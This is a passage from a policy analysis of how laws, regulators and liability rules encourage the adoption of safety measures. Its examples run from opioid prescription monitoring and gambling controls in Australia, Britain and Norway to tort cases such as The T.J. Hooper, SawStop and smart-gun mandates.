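Minnesota requires doctors and other prescribers to have an account with its prescription drug monitoring program and, in most cases, to search the program's database before prescribing an opioid, but state officials have little power to enforce the rule. *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers* (Sacarny, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) covers all 16,378 people who prescribed opioids in Minnesota during six months of 2023. About four in ten never searched the database, and two in ten had no account. Even among the tenth who prescribed most, 8% never searched. Those who never searched wrote 32% of the opioid prescriptions that patients filled, but only 11% of the total days of treatment, because most of them prescribed little.

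Sacarny and colleagues suggest that some prescribers don't know about the rule, some believe nobody enforces it, and some find the search too much trouble. Randomised trials found inexpensive remedies for the first and last of these problems. Letters explaining the requirement led more prescribers to open accounts and search, and doctors searched more often when the database was built into their patients' electronic records.

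Enforcement would also be easier than it is for seat belts. Police have to watch the road to find an unbelted driver, while Minnesota's system already records every prescription and search. The researchers found the missing searches by comparing the two sets of records, and state officials could do the same each month if the law let them act on the result.

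## Offer limits or impose them: gambling controls

A gambling business earns most from the customers a safety measure would restrain, whereas a doctor who skips a prescription database saves a few minutes but earns nothing from the patient's addiction. In the Australian state of Victoria, people who played gaming machines less than once a month lost an average of $158 in a year, and those who played at least weekly lost $8,212, according to the City of Greater Dandenong's *The Victorian Population Gambling and Health Study 2023*. (Australian amounts are in Australian dollars.) If a spending limit cut one weekly player's losses by a quarter, the venue would need 13 new occasional players to replace the money. In the adoption test, the commercial benefit is therefore negative even before equipment costs.

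### Four measures and three rules

Gambling regulators rely mainly on four measures:

- Pre-commitment, in which players set a limit before they start, on time or on the money they deposit, stake or lose. A binding limit stops play, while a non-binding one only warns.
- Self-exclusion, in which people ask operators to refuse their custom. A shared register sends one request to every operator that has joined it.
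- Identified play, which ties each bet to a person through a card or an account. Without it, a player who reaches a limit on one machine can move to the next.
- Affordability checks, in which the operator looks for signs that a customer can't afford the losses.

The law can allow operators to offer a measure, require them to offer it, or require players to use it. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared online gambling rules in 30 European countries in autumn 2024. Of these, 27 had some rule on limits, but only 11 made any limit compulsory.

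Even a compulsory limit can do little to restrict players. In several countries players must set a limit before they can bet, but the law does not cap it. Without a legal cap, some operators have allowed limits of millions of euros a month. Only seven of the 30 countries cap financial limits by law.

### A duty to offer: YourPlay

In December 2015, Victoria launched YourPlay, a pre-commitment scheme for every gaming machine in the state. Venues had to provide it, but use was voluntary for players. Hopes were high because a study had found that one in three players would use such a system, according to the Victorian Government's *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (2015).

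A player inserts a card, enters a PIN and plays as usual. The machine shows a warning at 75% and 90% of the player's limit. At 100% it pauses, and the player chooses whether to stop or continue.

All of the roughly 500 venues had installed the equipment and trained their staff by the launch. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that in 2017–18 players used the cards for only 0.01% of the turnover in hotels and clubs, and that in 170 venues nobody used a card all year. Judging by voluntary schemes elsewhere, the evaluators thought that 1% to 5% of turnover should have been achievable.

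Researchers posing as customers made 157 visits and tried to join:

| Result | Visits |
|---|---|
| Working card with the limit they asked for | 24 |
| Working card, but without that limit | 14 |
| Card that did not work | 31 |
| Only the venue's loyalty card | 30 |
| No card | 58 |

The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so on only 31% of visits. On ten visits they discouraged the researcher from joining.

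Some of this was probably incompetence, since staff who rarely issue cards forget how. Demand was weak too. Venue staff thought that ordinary players saw the scheme as meant for addicts, and that players with gambling problems did not want to know what they were spending. But the researchers were willing customers, and three quarters of them left without a working card, so the venues' conduct alone would have kept uptake low.

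About a quarter of the players who used the card said it helped them keep to their limits. The scheme cost $57.1 million over its first years, which the evaluators estimated at nearly $4,000 for each gambler who became better informed.

At Melbourne's casino, the card could even weaken protection. Inserting a card with limits set switched some machines into an unrestricted mode, which lifted the caps on bet size and spin speed. Players could set limits too high to take effect, so they could lose the other safeguards in return for little more than a running total of their spending.

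The evaluators advised the regulator to replace its collaborative approach with penalties, and to enrol people in YourPlay when they join a loyalty scheme, unless they decline. The government accepted all 23 recommendations in 2020, according to the summary of *Evaluation of YourPlay* (2020) on a policy research site.

### Prompting online gamblers

A website can show an offer to every customer, which a busy hotel may not do. Australia's rule for online bookmakers relies on this. Since May 2019 they have had to let customers set deposit limits and to prompt them regularly, as Hing, Browne and colleagues (2021) explain in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*. *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, by Heirene and Gainsbury, cites a survey of 564 Australian online bettors in which 24.5% had used a deposit limit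 at some time. The gap between this figure and YourPlay's is very large, although this one counts people and YourPlay's counts money.

In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) tested whether prompting people to set limits reduces their losses. A gambling site run from Finland's Åland Islands randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt at one of three moments or to see none. For 90 days, the researchers followed the 4,328 customers who mainly played online slot machines.

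| | No prompt | Prompt at registration | Prompt before first deposit | Prompt after first deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | 6.5% | 45.0% | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Of those, later raised or removed it | 40.6% | 31.4% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Typical loss among those who lost money (index) | 193 | 196 | 180 | 180 |

The company wanted to keep the real sums confidential, so the index sets the median result for the whole sample at 100. Customers prompted at registration set about seven times as many limits as the others, yet lost about as much. The same was true of the most active tenth of customers.

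Customers could set a limit of any amount and could raise or remove it after a seven-day wait. They could also have gambled on other sites, where the researchers could not track them. The trial therefore shows that prompting customers to set a weak limit doesn't cut losses, but it did not test a strict limit.

Reminders work even less well on people who have already refused. Heirene and Gainsbury tested messages about setting a limit in a trial with 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites. The messages raised the odds of setting a limit about eightfold, but only 0.71% of the people who received one set a limit within five days, against 0.08% of those who did not.

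Gamblers who set limits went on to bet less than those who did not. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* reports a similar result for heavy gamblers a year later. In both comparisons people chose whether to set a limit, so the difference may reflect an earlier decision to cut down.

### A register that every firm must join

GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling, began in 2018. A person can sign up for six months, one year or five years, and after that period the exclusion continues until they ask to end it.

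At first operators could choose whether to join GAMSTOP, according to Paterson, of the law firm Harris Hagan. This was a serious gap, because someone trying to stop gambling can relapse if even one site is still open to them. The regulator already had a rule on shared self-exclusion and reminded operators of it in a letter in April 2018, according to Wiggin's *Gambling Commission announces that all online gambling operators must participate in GAMSTOP*. Nearly two years later some had still not joined.

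In January 2020 the Gambling Commission made participation in GAMSTOP, a self-exclusion scheme, a licence condition for more than 200 online operators, with a deadline of 31 March (*Online operators required to participate in GAMSTOP from March*, 2020). Three days after the deadline, it suspended the licences of two operators, Prophet and Sportito (*Two operators licences suspended for failure to participate in GAMSTOP*, 2020). Both then joined and got their licences back, according to Harris Hagan. By April, 134,649 people had registered with GAMSTOP, according to the campaign group CARE (*Innovative gambling self-exclusion scheme continues to grow*, 2020). The Commission later extended the requirement to firms that take bets by telephone and email.

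GAMSTOP is as optional for players as YourPlay, so something else must explain its better result. Players make one request online, without relying on an employee of a business that would lose money from it. Operators must refuse named people, which an inspector can check. A suspended licence stops all of a firm's income, which costs it far more than losing the excluded customers. GAMSTOP still does nothing for people who don't recognise that they have a problem.

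Britain's rules on gambling limits are still closer to a duty to offer them than a duty to impose them. Since October 2025, operators have had to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. The Finnish trial suggests that this will increase the number of limits set much more than it reduces losses.

Operators must run financial checks whether or not the customer wants them. Since February 2025, British operators have had to check public information for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in a month. The Commission has also piloted more detailed checks for people with larger losses.

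A spending check is weaker when it relies on the customer's word. Swedish operators must contact customers who deposit more than 10,000 kronor (about €880) a month. *What do they say they are doing?*, a study of the operators' own plans, found that customers who say they can afford the spending often get past the limit. Germany has a stricter rule, which caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all licensed sites and uses a central file to enforce the cap. Customers who want a higher limit must prove their financial standing every year.

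### Norway makes the card compulsory

In 2001 more than 100 private firms ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as grocery shops and bus stations. After a long court fight with those firms, the government removed every machine in mid-2007. From 2009 the state-owned company Norsk Tipping installed about a fifth as many machines of a new type, called Multix. A Multix machine works only with a personal card and enforces a maximum loss.

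Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, combined surveys of about 28,000 people. The table gives the estimated share who had taken part in each form of gambling during the previous year.

| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines, later Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
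| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games and bingo | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Few people answer such surveys (about 4% of those approached in 2020), so small changes in the results are unreliable. But the fall in machine play is far too large to be a survey error.

According to the Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority's *Norske pengespel* (2021), Norwegians lost 4.4 billion kroner on slot machines in 2006 and 2.0 billion in 2007, when the machines ran for only half the year. Losses on all legal gambling fell from 10.9 billion to 9.3 billion.

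These figures measure the ban, which came two years before the card. The card's effect is harder to isolate because the new machines were also fewer. *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) reports that spending, calls to the gambling helpline and the rate of gambling problems all rose when the new machines arrived, but stayed below their levels before the ban. Gamblers in Norway therefore fared worse with the carded machines than with none, but better than with the old ones.

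The evidence on addiction is mixed. SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* reports no significant change in problem gambling between surveys before and after the ban, while Rossow's summary of other surveys shows a fall among adults. *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reports that a later University of Bergen survey found gambling problems had halved. By then Norway had also tightened its loss limits, blocked payments to foreign operators and restricted advertising, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the card.

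Norsk Tipping's general loss limit is loose, at 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, or 240,000 a year. Limits are lower for the riskiest games, and customers under 20 can lose at most 2,000 kroner a month in total, according to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit*. The company lowered the limits for people aged 20 to 24 in February 2025, according to Lottery Daily's *Norsk Tipping lowers loss limits for young players* (2025).

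### Where the gamblers go

Strict rules on one supplier can send customers to another, an effect called displacement. After Norway removed its slot machines, players' losses on other legal games rose by about 0.8 billion kroner in 2007, roughly a third of the fall in machine losses. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. The largest percentage rise, 53%, was at bingo halls, which had gambling machines of their own.

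Foreign websites are the greater worry because no Norwegian limit applies there. After the ban, the share of people using them rose by 0.6 percentage points, while the share playing machines fell by 17 percentage points. But these figures can hide a shift to foreign sites among the heaviest gamblers, who matter most. The regulator estimated that Norwegians staked at least 6.3 billion kroner on foreign sites in 2007, which its totals for legal gambling exclude.

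A simple calculation shows how much displacement a limit can survive. Let *s* be the share of the prevented losses that moves to unregulated sites, and *h* the harm done by each krone lost there compared with each krone lost legally. The share of the expected benefit that remains is:

**1 − *s* × *h***

If 30% of the money moves to sites where each krone does twice as much harm, 40% of the benefit is left. The limit does net harm only if the share of money that moves (*s*) times the relative harm per krone (*h*) exceeds 1, for example if more than half the money moves to sites that are twice as harmful.

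*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* summarises a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, in which very few gambled elsewhere after reaching the limit. The survey probably missed customers who had left Norsk Tipping altogether. The article also cites a review which concluded from Norway's experience that compulsory limits may be the only effective kind, but warned that the riskiest gamblers might move to unregulated sites.

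Norway also tried to draw players back from foreign sites. In 2014 Norsk Tipping opened its own online casino, with compulsory limits. Use of foreign sites then stayed roughly stable, even though those sites were advertising more heavily. But many more Norwegians played online casino games, which is a problem for a policy meant to reduce harm.

### Three Australian states

Tasmania came closest to copying Norway. In June 2022 its regulator, the Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission, recommended a compulsory card for every gaming machine in its *Investigation of harm minimisation technologies* (2022), and the government accepted every recommendation. The card would have capped each player's losses at $100 a day and $5,000 a year. The government deferred it in November 2024 and dropped it in January 2026.

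Both sides appealed to freedom. Ministers wanted to protect people's "free choice" (Tasmanian Government, 2024). Michael Ferguson, the minister who had announced the card, disagreed, arguing in *Deloitte's major report supports moving forward with pokies reform* (2026) that the card lets players decide in advance what they are willing to lose, and takes nothing from the great majority. That is true of occasional players, but the $5,000 cap would have restricted the heavy players it was meant for, since it is well below what Victoria's weekly players lose in an average year.

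Venues had a real grievance about jobs and revenue. Deloitte's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025), written for the government, estimated that the card would cut players' gambling losses by 23% to 46%, after counting money that moved to other gambling. In its central scenario, gaming and hospitality together lose $395 million of economic activity by 2030 and the rest of the economy gains $625 million, with about 209 more jobs overall. These are modelled figures that depend on assumptions about how players would behave. If they are roughly right, the losers are a small group of hotels, clubs and casinos that know they would lose, while the gains are spread across people who are unlikely to connect them with a gaming card.

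Norway faced the same problem with charities, which had received a share of slot machine income. Humanitarian organisations' gambling income fell by 53% in 2007, and the government set aside 500 million kroner to compensate charities for 2008. Such compensation can reduce opposition without weakening the rule.

A card that records every bet raises fair privacy concerns, and the evaluation of YourPlay found that players worried about government monitoring. But Tasmania's replacement is hardly more private, because venues must install facial recognition to spot people who have excluded themselves, which means scanning everyone who walks in.

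The replacement package also allows cash machines in venues and introduces tickets for moving credit between machines. The tickets need no registration and carry no loss limits, according to Focus Gaming News' *Tasmania confirms new rules for gaming machines*. Deloitte had warned that cashless play without such limits tends to raise losses, because players no longer have to pause to fetch more money. *New pokies policies will make things worse for problem gamblers* (Holmes, 2026) reported in July that the regulator, which the government had not consulted, said the measures could make things worse for problem gamblers.

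Victoria announced in July 2023 that it would make pre-commitment universal. Charles Livingstone, a gambling researcher, welcomed the plan but pointed out that it had no timeline (Medianet, 2023). The government introduced a bill in 2024. In January 2026 Tasmania's Treasurer was still promising to "monitor progress interstate" on the card (Tasmanian Government, 2026).

New South Wales chose to trial cashless gambling. In another statement issued through Medianet (2023), the campaigner Tim Costello called the trial "unnecessary and shambolic" and urged the state to follow Victoria. He argued that a compulsory card would also reduce money laundering, since criminals can feed cash into anonymous machines. Joining the trial was voluntary and very few players took part, so it provided little evidence about a compulsory scheme. An independent panel nevertheless recommended statewide account-based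 play in late 2024.

### If the legislature will not bind the player

A legislature that won't compel players to use gambling controls can still write a better duty for firms than Victoria did in 2015. It can have a separate body, such as GAMSTOP, offer the controls instead of the venue, or it can enrol every customer who doesn't decline. YourPlay's evaluators also suggested charging venues where few people use the card. Venues would then pay for low uptake as well as for missing equipment, which is closer to a performance standard.

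The charge would have to be based on the number of limits that actually restrain someone. If it were based only on the number of cards in use, a venue could give every customer a card with a million-dollar limit.

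## Set liability so that it encourages adoption

Even without a statute, a court can make a firm pay for leaving out a safety measure, whereas a regulator needs one before it can charge a gambling venue for low uptake of safety tools. How well liability encourages adoption depends partly on details that legislators seldom think of as safety policy, such as which documents a jury may see.

### Tugs without radios

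In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified that they had heard the weather forecasts the government broadcast by radio twice a day. The Hooper and the Montrose carried only their masters' own radios, and neither worked properly.

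No statute required a radio on such a tug. The law on ships' radio covered steamers carrying 50 or more people, and it required a transmitter to summon help, not a receiver for forecasts. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), still found a duty to carry a radio. He relied mainly on usual practice, since one tug master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, though many of the sets belonged to the masters.

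The appeal judges in *The T.J. Hooper* saw the practice differently. Hand (1932) wrote that the industry had no general custom of carrying radios, because only one towing company had supplied them to its tugs. The court still held the two tugs unseaworthy. Hand accepted that usual practice is normally good evidence of reasonable care, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of barges had no other way to get the warnings. The tugs' owner had to pay half the value of the lost barges, and the barges' owner bore the other half because the barges had not been fit for the voyage.

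If following industry custom were always a sufficient defense, no firm would be negligent until most of its rivals had adopted a safety measure, and an industry could avoid liability by adopting nothing. Hand's ruling removed that protection, but the courts took more than four years to reach it, and no tug owner in 1928 could have been sure how they would rule. With a statute, every owner would have known the rule in advance.

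### The Hand formula

Hand later put the reasoning into algebra. The case concerned the Anna C, a barge full of flour that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had been aboard to notice the leak, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

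***B* < *P* × *L***

Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $5 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. Sprinklers would cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance of a fire to 0.4%, which prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so an owner who doesn't install them is negligent. Adding a night guard would cost another $25,000 a year and cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, which prevents only $10,000 of expected harm. An owner with sprinklers is therefore not negligent for going without a guard, even though the guard would cost less than the original $50,000 of expected harm. *P* should be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm, given the precautions already in place.

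Courts seldom have such figures, and Hand did not calculate anything in the Anna C case. He wrote that the danger varies with place and time, so an attendant is more necessary in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that someone should have been aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour. The barge's owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

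The formula helps determine the avoided liability in the adoption test. If every victim sued and courts judged accurately, the warehouse would save $30,000 a year in expected damages by spending $20,000 on sprinklers. If only half the victims sued, it would save $15,000 and be better off without the sprinklers.

### What obeying a statute is worth in court

In most American states, breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, and in many it is conclusive. Obeying one helps the defence much less, since a jury may still find that a reasonable firm would have done more. The usual reason is that a statute sets a minimum, and was often written years before the accident with other dangers in mind, as the radio law was.

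The main exception is pre-emption, where federal law displaces a claim under state law. The US Supreme Court has reached opposite results on pre-emption in two cases about the same federal standard for protecting people in cars.

Alexis Geier hit a tree in 1992 in a 1987 Honda Accord, suffered serious injuries despite wearing a seat belt, and sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Under Elizabeth Dole's 1984 order, carmakers had to fit automatic protection to only some of their 1987 cars, and could choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that her claim could not go ahead, because a state rule requiring airbags in every car would have defeated the government's plan. The government had wanted a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to avoid a public backlash like the one against the starter interlock.

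Thanh Williamson died in a collision in 2002 while sitting in a rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. The seat had only a lap belt. The federal standard let carmakers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, and Mazda made the same argument as Honda. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), all eight justices who took part rejected that argument, so the family could sue. The government had allowed the choice largely because it thought shoulder belts in those seats were not worth the cost, and it was not trying to keep a variety of belts on the road.

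A firm that is offered a choice of safety measures thus can't be sure that picking the cheaper one protects it from liability. Its protection depends on why the regulator offered the choice, which a court may decide decades later. Congress wrote into the car safety law that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from ordinary liability, but the majority in *Geier* still found that the lawsuit conflicted with the federal standard.

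Makers of medical devices have stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. The Court's reasoning is the best argument for pre-emption. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may demand a design that is worse for patients overall. This argument is persuasive when an expert agency has examined the particular product, but much weaker for a general minimum standard like the one on rear seat belts, because nobody in government had judged the Mazda's seat to be safe enough.

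### When a safer product condemns the old ones

In 1999 Stephen Gass invented SawStop, which senses when a table saw's blade touches skin and stops it within five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut when they might otherwise have lost a finger. Adler, a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, says that Gass and two colleagues spent several years trying to license the device to table saw makers. When that failed, they started their own company in November 2004. They also petitioned the commission for a mandatory standard.

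In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who installed and repaired floors, badly injured a hand on a Ryobi saw that had cost $179. A jury awarded him $1.5 million. According to Judge Torruella's opinion in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011), Gass had shown SawStop to Ryobi in 2000, and none of the major manufacturers had adopted it by the time of the appeal. Osorio alleged that they shared an understanding that if one of them used the device, the others would face more liability for leaving it out.

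That allegation has some support. Salon (2013) reported that court records and testimony showed companies worrying about liability for accidents with conventional saws if a way to prevent severe injuries became widely used. The worry makes sense under the Hand formula. Once a big manufacturer sells a protected saw, an injured user can show a jury a working alternative and its price. This makes rivals' saws and the manufacturer's own older models harder to defend. The first firm to adopt SawStop would therefore have raised legal costs for itself and its rivals, so they all had a reason to hope that none of them would adopt it.

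The Osorio verdict weakened that reason, because Ryobi lost even though no major rival used the device. The appeals court rejected Ryobi's argument that Osorio had to prove a safer saw would be equally light and cheap. Under Massachusetts law, the jury could weigh the danger against the cost and weight of a safer design, and an injured person may argue that a whole industry's standards are too low. Gass had testified that the device would add less than $150 to the price. That could nearly double the price of a $179 saw, so another jury might reasonably have found for Ryobi.

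Adoption faced obstacles besides liability. The Power Tool Institute (2006), which represents manufacturers, disputed Gass's account of why they had refused, and its *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* lists the industry's other objections. Gass's company, SawStop, had asked for a royalty of 8% of the retail price. Each time the brake fires, which sometimes happens by mistake, the owner needs a new blade for $60 to $80 and a new cartridge for $95 to $130. SawStop also sued the manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired against it. Pro Remodeler's *A Question of Liability* reports that a court dismissed the complaint in July 2014. An appeals court later revived part of it, but that part failed because SawStop had sued too late.

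By 2023 the positions had reversed. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes an exchange in which the head of Grizzly, a rival manufacturer, asked for a licence and SawStop's chief executive replied that none was likely soon. The commission was still considering a mandatory standard, about twenty years after the petition. A mandate then could have left manufacturers dependent on a competitor's patents, so a legislator in this position would need to settle licensing terms first.

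### Records and repairs as evidence

Interviews by Miller and Tucker help explain why state rules on evidence discouraged hospitals from adopting electronic records. Before the rules, lawyers on both sides often agreed to leave electronic evidence out of a case. Afterwards, hospitals had to hand it over, and industry specialists estimated that the computer experts needed for this raised the cost of a legal team by half.

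Careful doctors also had something to fear. In Arizona, a radiologist opened a patient's file to review it before giving evidence, and the software stamped the file as modified. The court did not admit the time-stamp because the state had no clear rules then, but under the newer rules a lawyer could use such a time-stamp to suggest tampering. Meanwhile, from 2009 the federal government offered about $44,000 per doctor to promote the software that these rules discouraged.

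Congress showed one way round this with a 2005 law that lets hospitals send reports of medical errors to specialist safety organisations and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits. Patients' lawyers can still get the medical record. The law therefore protects the extra analysis that a hospital would not otherwise do, while victims keep the evidence that would have existed anyway.

American courts apply a similar idea to repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant's lawyer would like to present the repair as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage people from making repairs. Most states have a comparable rule.

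The protection has gaps, which matter more to a manufacturer than to a landlord. A jury can still hear about the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible when the defendant denies it. The federal rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so a company that improves a product in March gets no protection against a person whom the old version injures in June. Most courts also let a jury hear about a safer design that another company adopted, which is what the saw manufacturers feared. Some states do not apply their rule to every claim over a defective product. Galasso and Luo (2024) note in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. A legislator could close the timing gap by protecting any improvement, whether it came before or after the injury, but injured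 people would then lose some of their best evidence that the company knew of the danger.

### New Jersey's smart guns

A mandate can also depend on a badly chosen condition. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to promote personalised handguns, often called smart guns, which only an authorised user can fire. Once the state's attorney general found that such a gun was on sale anywhere in the United States, New Jersey dealers would have three years to stop selling almost all other handguns. Supporters hoped a guaranteed market would encourage manufacturers to develop the technology.

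The law gave opponents of gun control a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every shop in the country. In 2014 a Maryland dealer, Andy Raymond, announced that he would sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a special wristwatch. He dropped the plan within days after receiving death threats. A California gun shop linked with the pistol denied selling it. Late that year the attorney general concluded that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because another person could fire it if the watch was within about ten inches.

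The mandate explains only part of the hostility. The pistol and watch together cost about $1,800, many owners doubted that electronics would work in an emergency, and customers had boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after it agreed with the Clinton administration to, among other things, develop smart guns. But threats against a Maryland shop over a product that nobody there would have had to buy are hard to explain without New Jersey's law. The law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, evidently agreed, and in 2014 she offered to seek its repeal if the National Rifle Association would stop obstructing the technology. In 2019 the state replaced the ban with a requirement that, once a state commission approves any smart guns, dealers offer at least one of them.

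Under the conditional law suggested for carmakers' pledges, adopting the measure helps an industry avoid regulation, whereas in New Jersey a single sale would have triggered regulation. A legislature that wants to wait until a technology is ready would do better to set a date for the mandate, or to make it depend on several competing products and an independent test, so that no single seller can trigger the duty for everyone else.

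### Whether lawsuits produce safer products

Research on medical devices by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on which company bears the risk, though companies often say that liability discourages innovation. All three of their studies use difference-in-differences, like the seat belt research.

| Event | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
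| Lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials, from 1990 | Patents on implants against other medical devices | Down 36% |
| Publicity about radiation overdoses from scanners, from 2009 | Patents on radiation safety against other features of the same devices | Up over 100% |
| Major lawsuits against device manufacturers, 1995 to 2020 | New products in categories with and without lawsuits | Down about 40% during the lawsuits |

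The chilling effect in the first study came, unusually, through suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 as its products failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. DuPont and other large suppliers earned little from implants and began to withdraw from the whole market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were, and still found the 36% fall in patents. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from other suppliers. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not suffer. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from greater safety.

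The second study, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), looked at what happened after a Los Angeles hospital disclosed in October 2009 that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. It found that companies responded with simple improvements, such as high-dose alerts, and with a long-shelved method of building images from X-rays that needs much less radiation. Hospitals also replaced their scanners sooner. Liability law had not changed, so this is evidence of what happens when customers suddenly care more about a risk. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason hospitals cared, but the study doesn't separate it from concern for patients or reputation.

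The third study, which followed 45 leading manufacturers, comes closest to measuring the effect of being sued. During a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, a company was about 40% less likely to submit a new product to the regulator in the category the lawsuit concerned. Its rivals in that category also slowed down, but by less. New products recovered soon after the case ended, patenting did not slow, and the devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits caused fewer deaths and injuries. Lawsuits therefore seem to delay new products and make them safer. The delay does harm if the new product would have been a safety measure.

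Galasso and Luo also found that the chance of a lawsuit depended significantly on whether accident reports were public. Between 1999 and 2019 the regulator collected reports on 100 types of device in an undisclosed database. A government that requires firms to publish incidents therefore also changes their liability.

Earlier work suggests that liability increases innovation on average. Galasso and Luo cite a study which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research in the 1980s. They also cite their own finding that companies patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. The first finding is only a correlation, and companies with risky products may need both more insurance and more research. Together, the studies give little support for a general cut in liability. The clearest harm came when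 liability fell on suppliers that had little to gain from staying in the market and no control over the product's design.

### Safe harbours compared

Congress addressed the implant problem in 1998 by exempting materials suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. It has set different conditions in other areas, and several states have added their own.

| Law | Does protection depend on adopting a safety measure? | Did uptake rise? |
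|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996), online platforms | No, for most claims over what users post | Moderation is now common, but no good comparison shows that the law caused it |
| Biomaterials Access Assurance Act (1998), implant suppliers | No, but the supplier must stay out of design and production | Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later |
| SAFETY Act (2002), anti-terrorism technology | Yes, on selling a technology that the government has approved | Approvals grew from a handful to hundreds, though nobody knows how many products would have existed anyway |
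| State cybersecurity laws, from Ohio in 2018 | Yes, on running a security programme that follows a recognised standard | Unknown |

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a perverse court decision. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, largely because it had tried to police its message boards. Another court had already cleared a rival, CompuServe, that did not review what users posted, so the safest course was apparently not to review posts at all. Section 230 protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. It also says that a service is not to be treated as the publisher of what its users write, and the courts soon read this to cover even a service that knows about a harmful post and leaves it up.

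The law thus removed the penalty for moderating and most of the penalty for failing to moderate. Services with a commercial reason to moderate, such as keeping advertisers, could do so safely, but sites that profited from abuse could safely ignore it. Under the adoption test, this is close to unconditional immunity.

The SAFETY Act made protection from liability depend on a product's quality. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the company's liability after a terrorist attack can't exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry. A higher level of approval also gives the company a legal presumption that it isn't liable for the product's design. The department approved the first products in 2004 and later approved the security arrangements of sports stadiums.

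The protection applies only if the department declares that an attack was terrorism under the Act, which it appears never to have done. This makes it hard for a company to judge in advance what an approval is worth. In 2017 a gunman firing from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert. MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims, seeking a ruling that the Act barred their claims because MGM's security contractor held an approval. The lawsuits caused an outcry, and in 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million.

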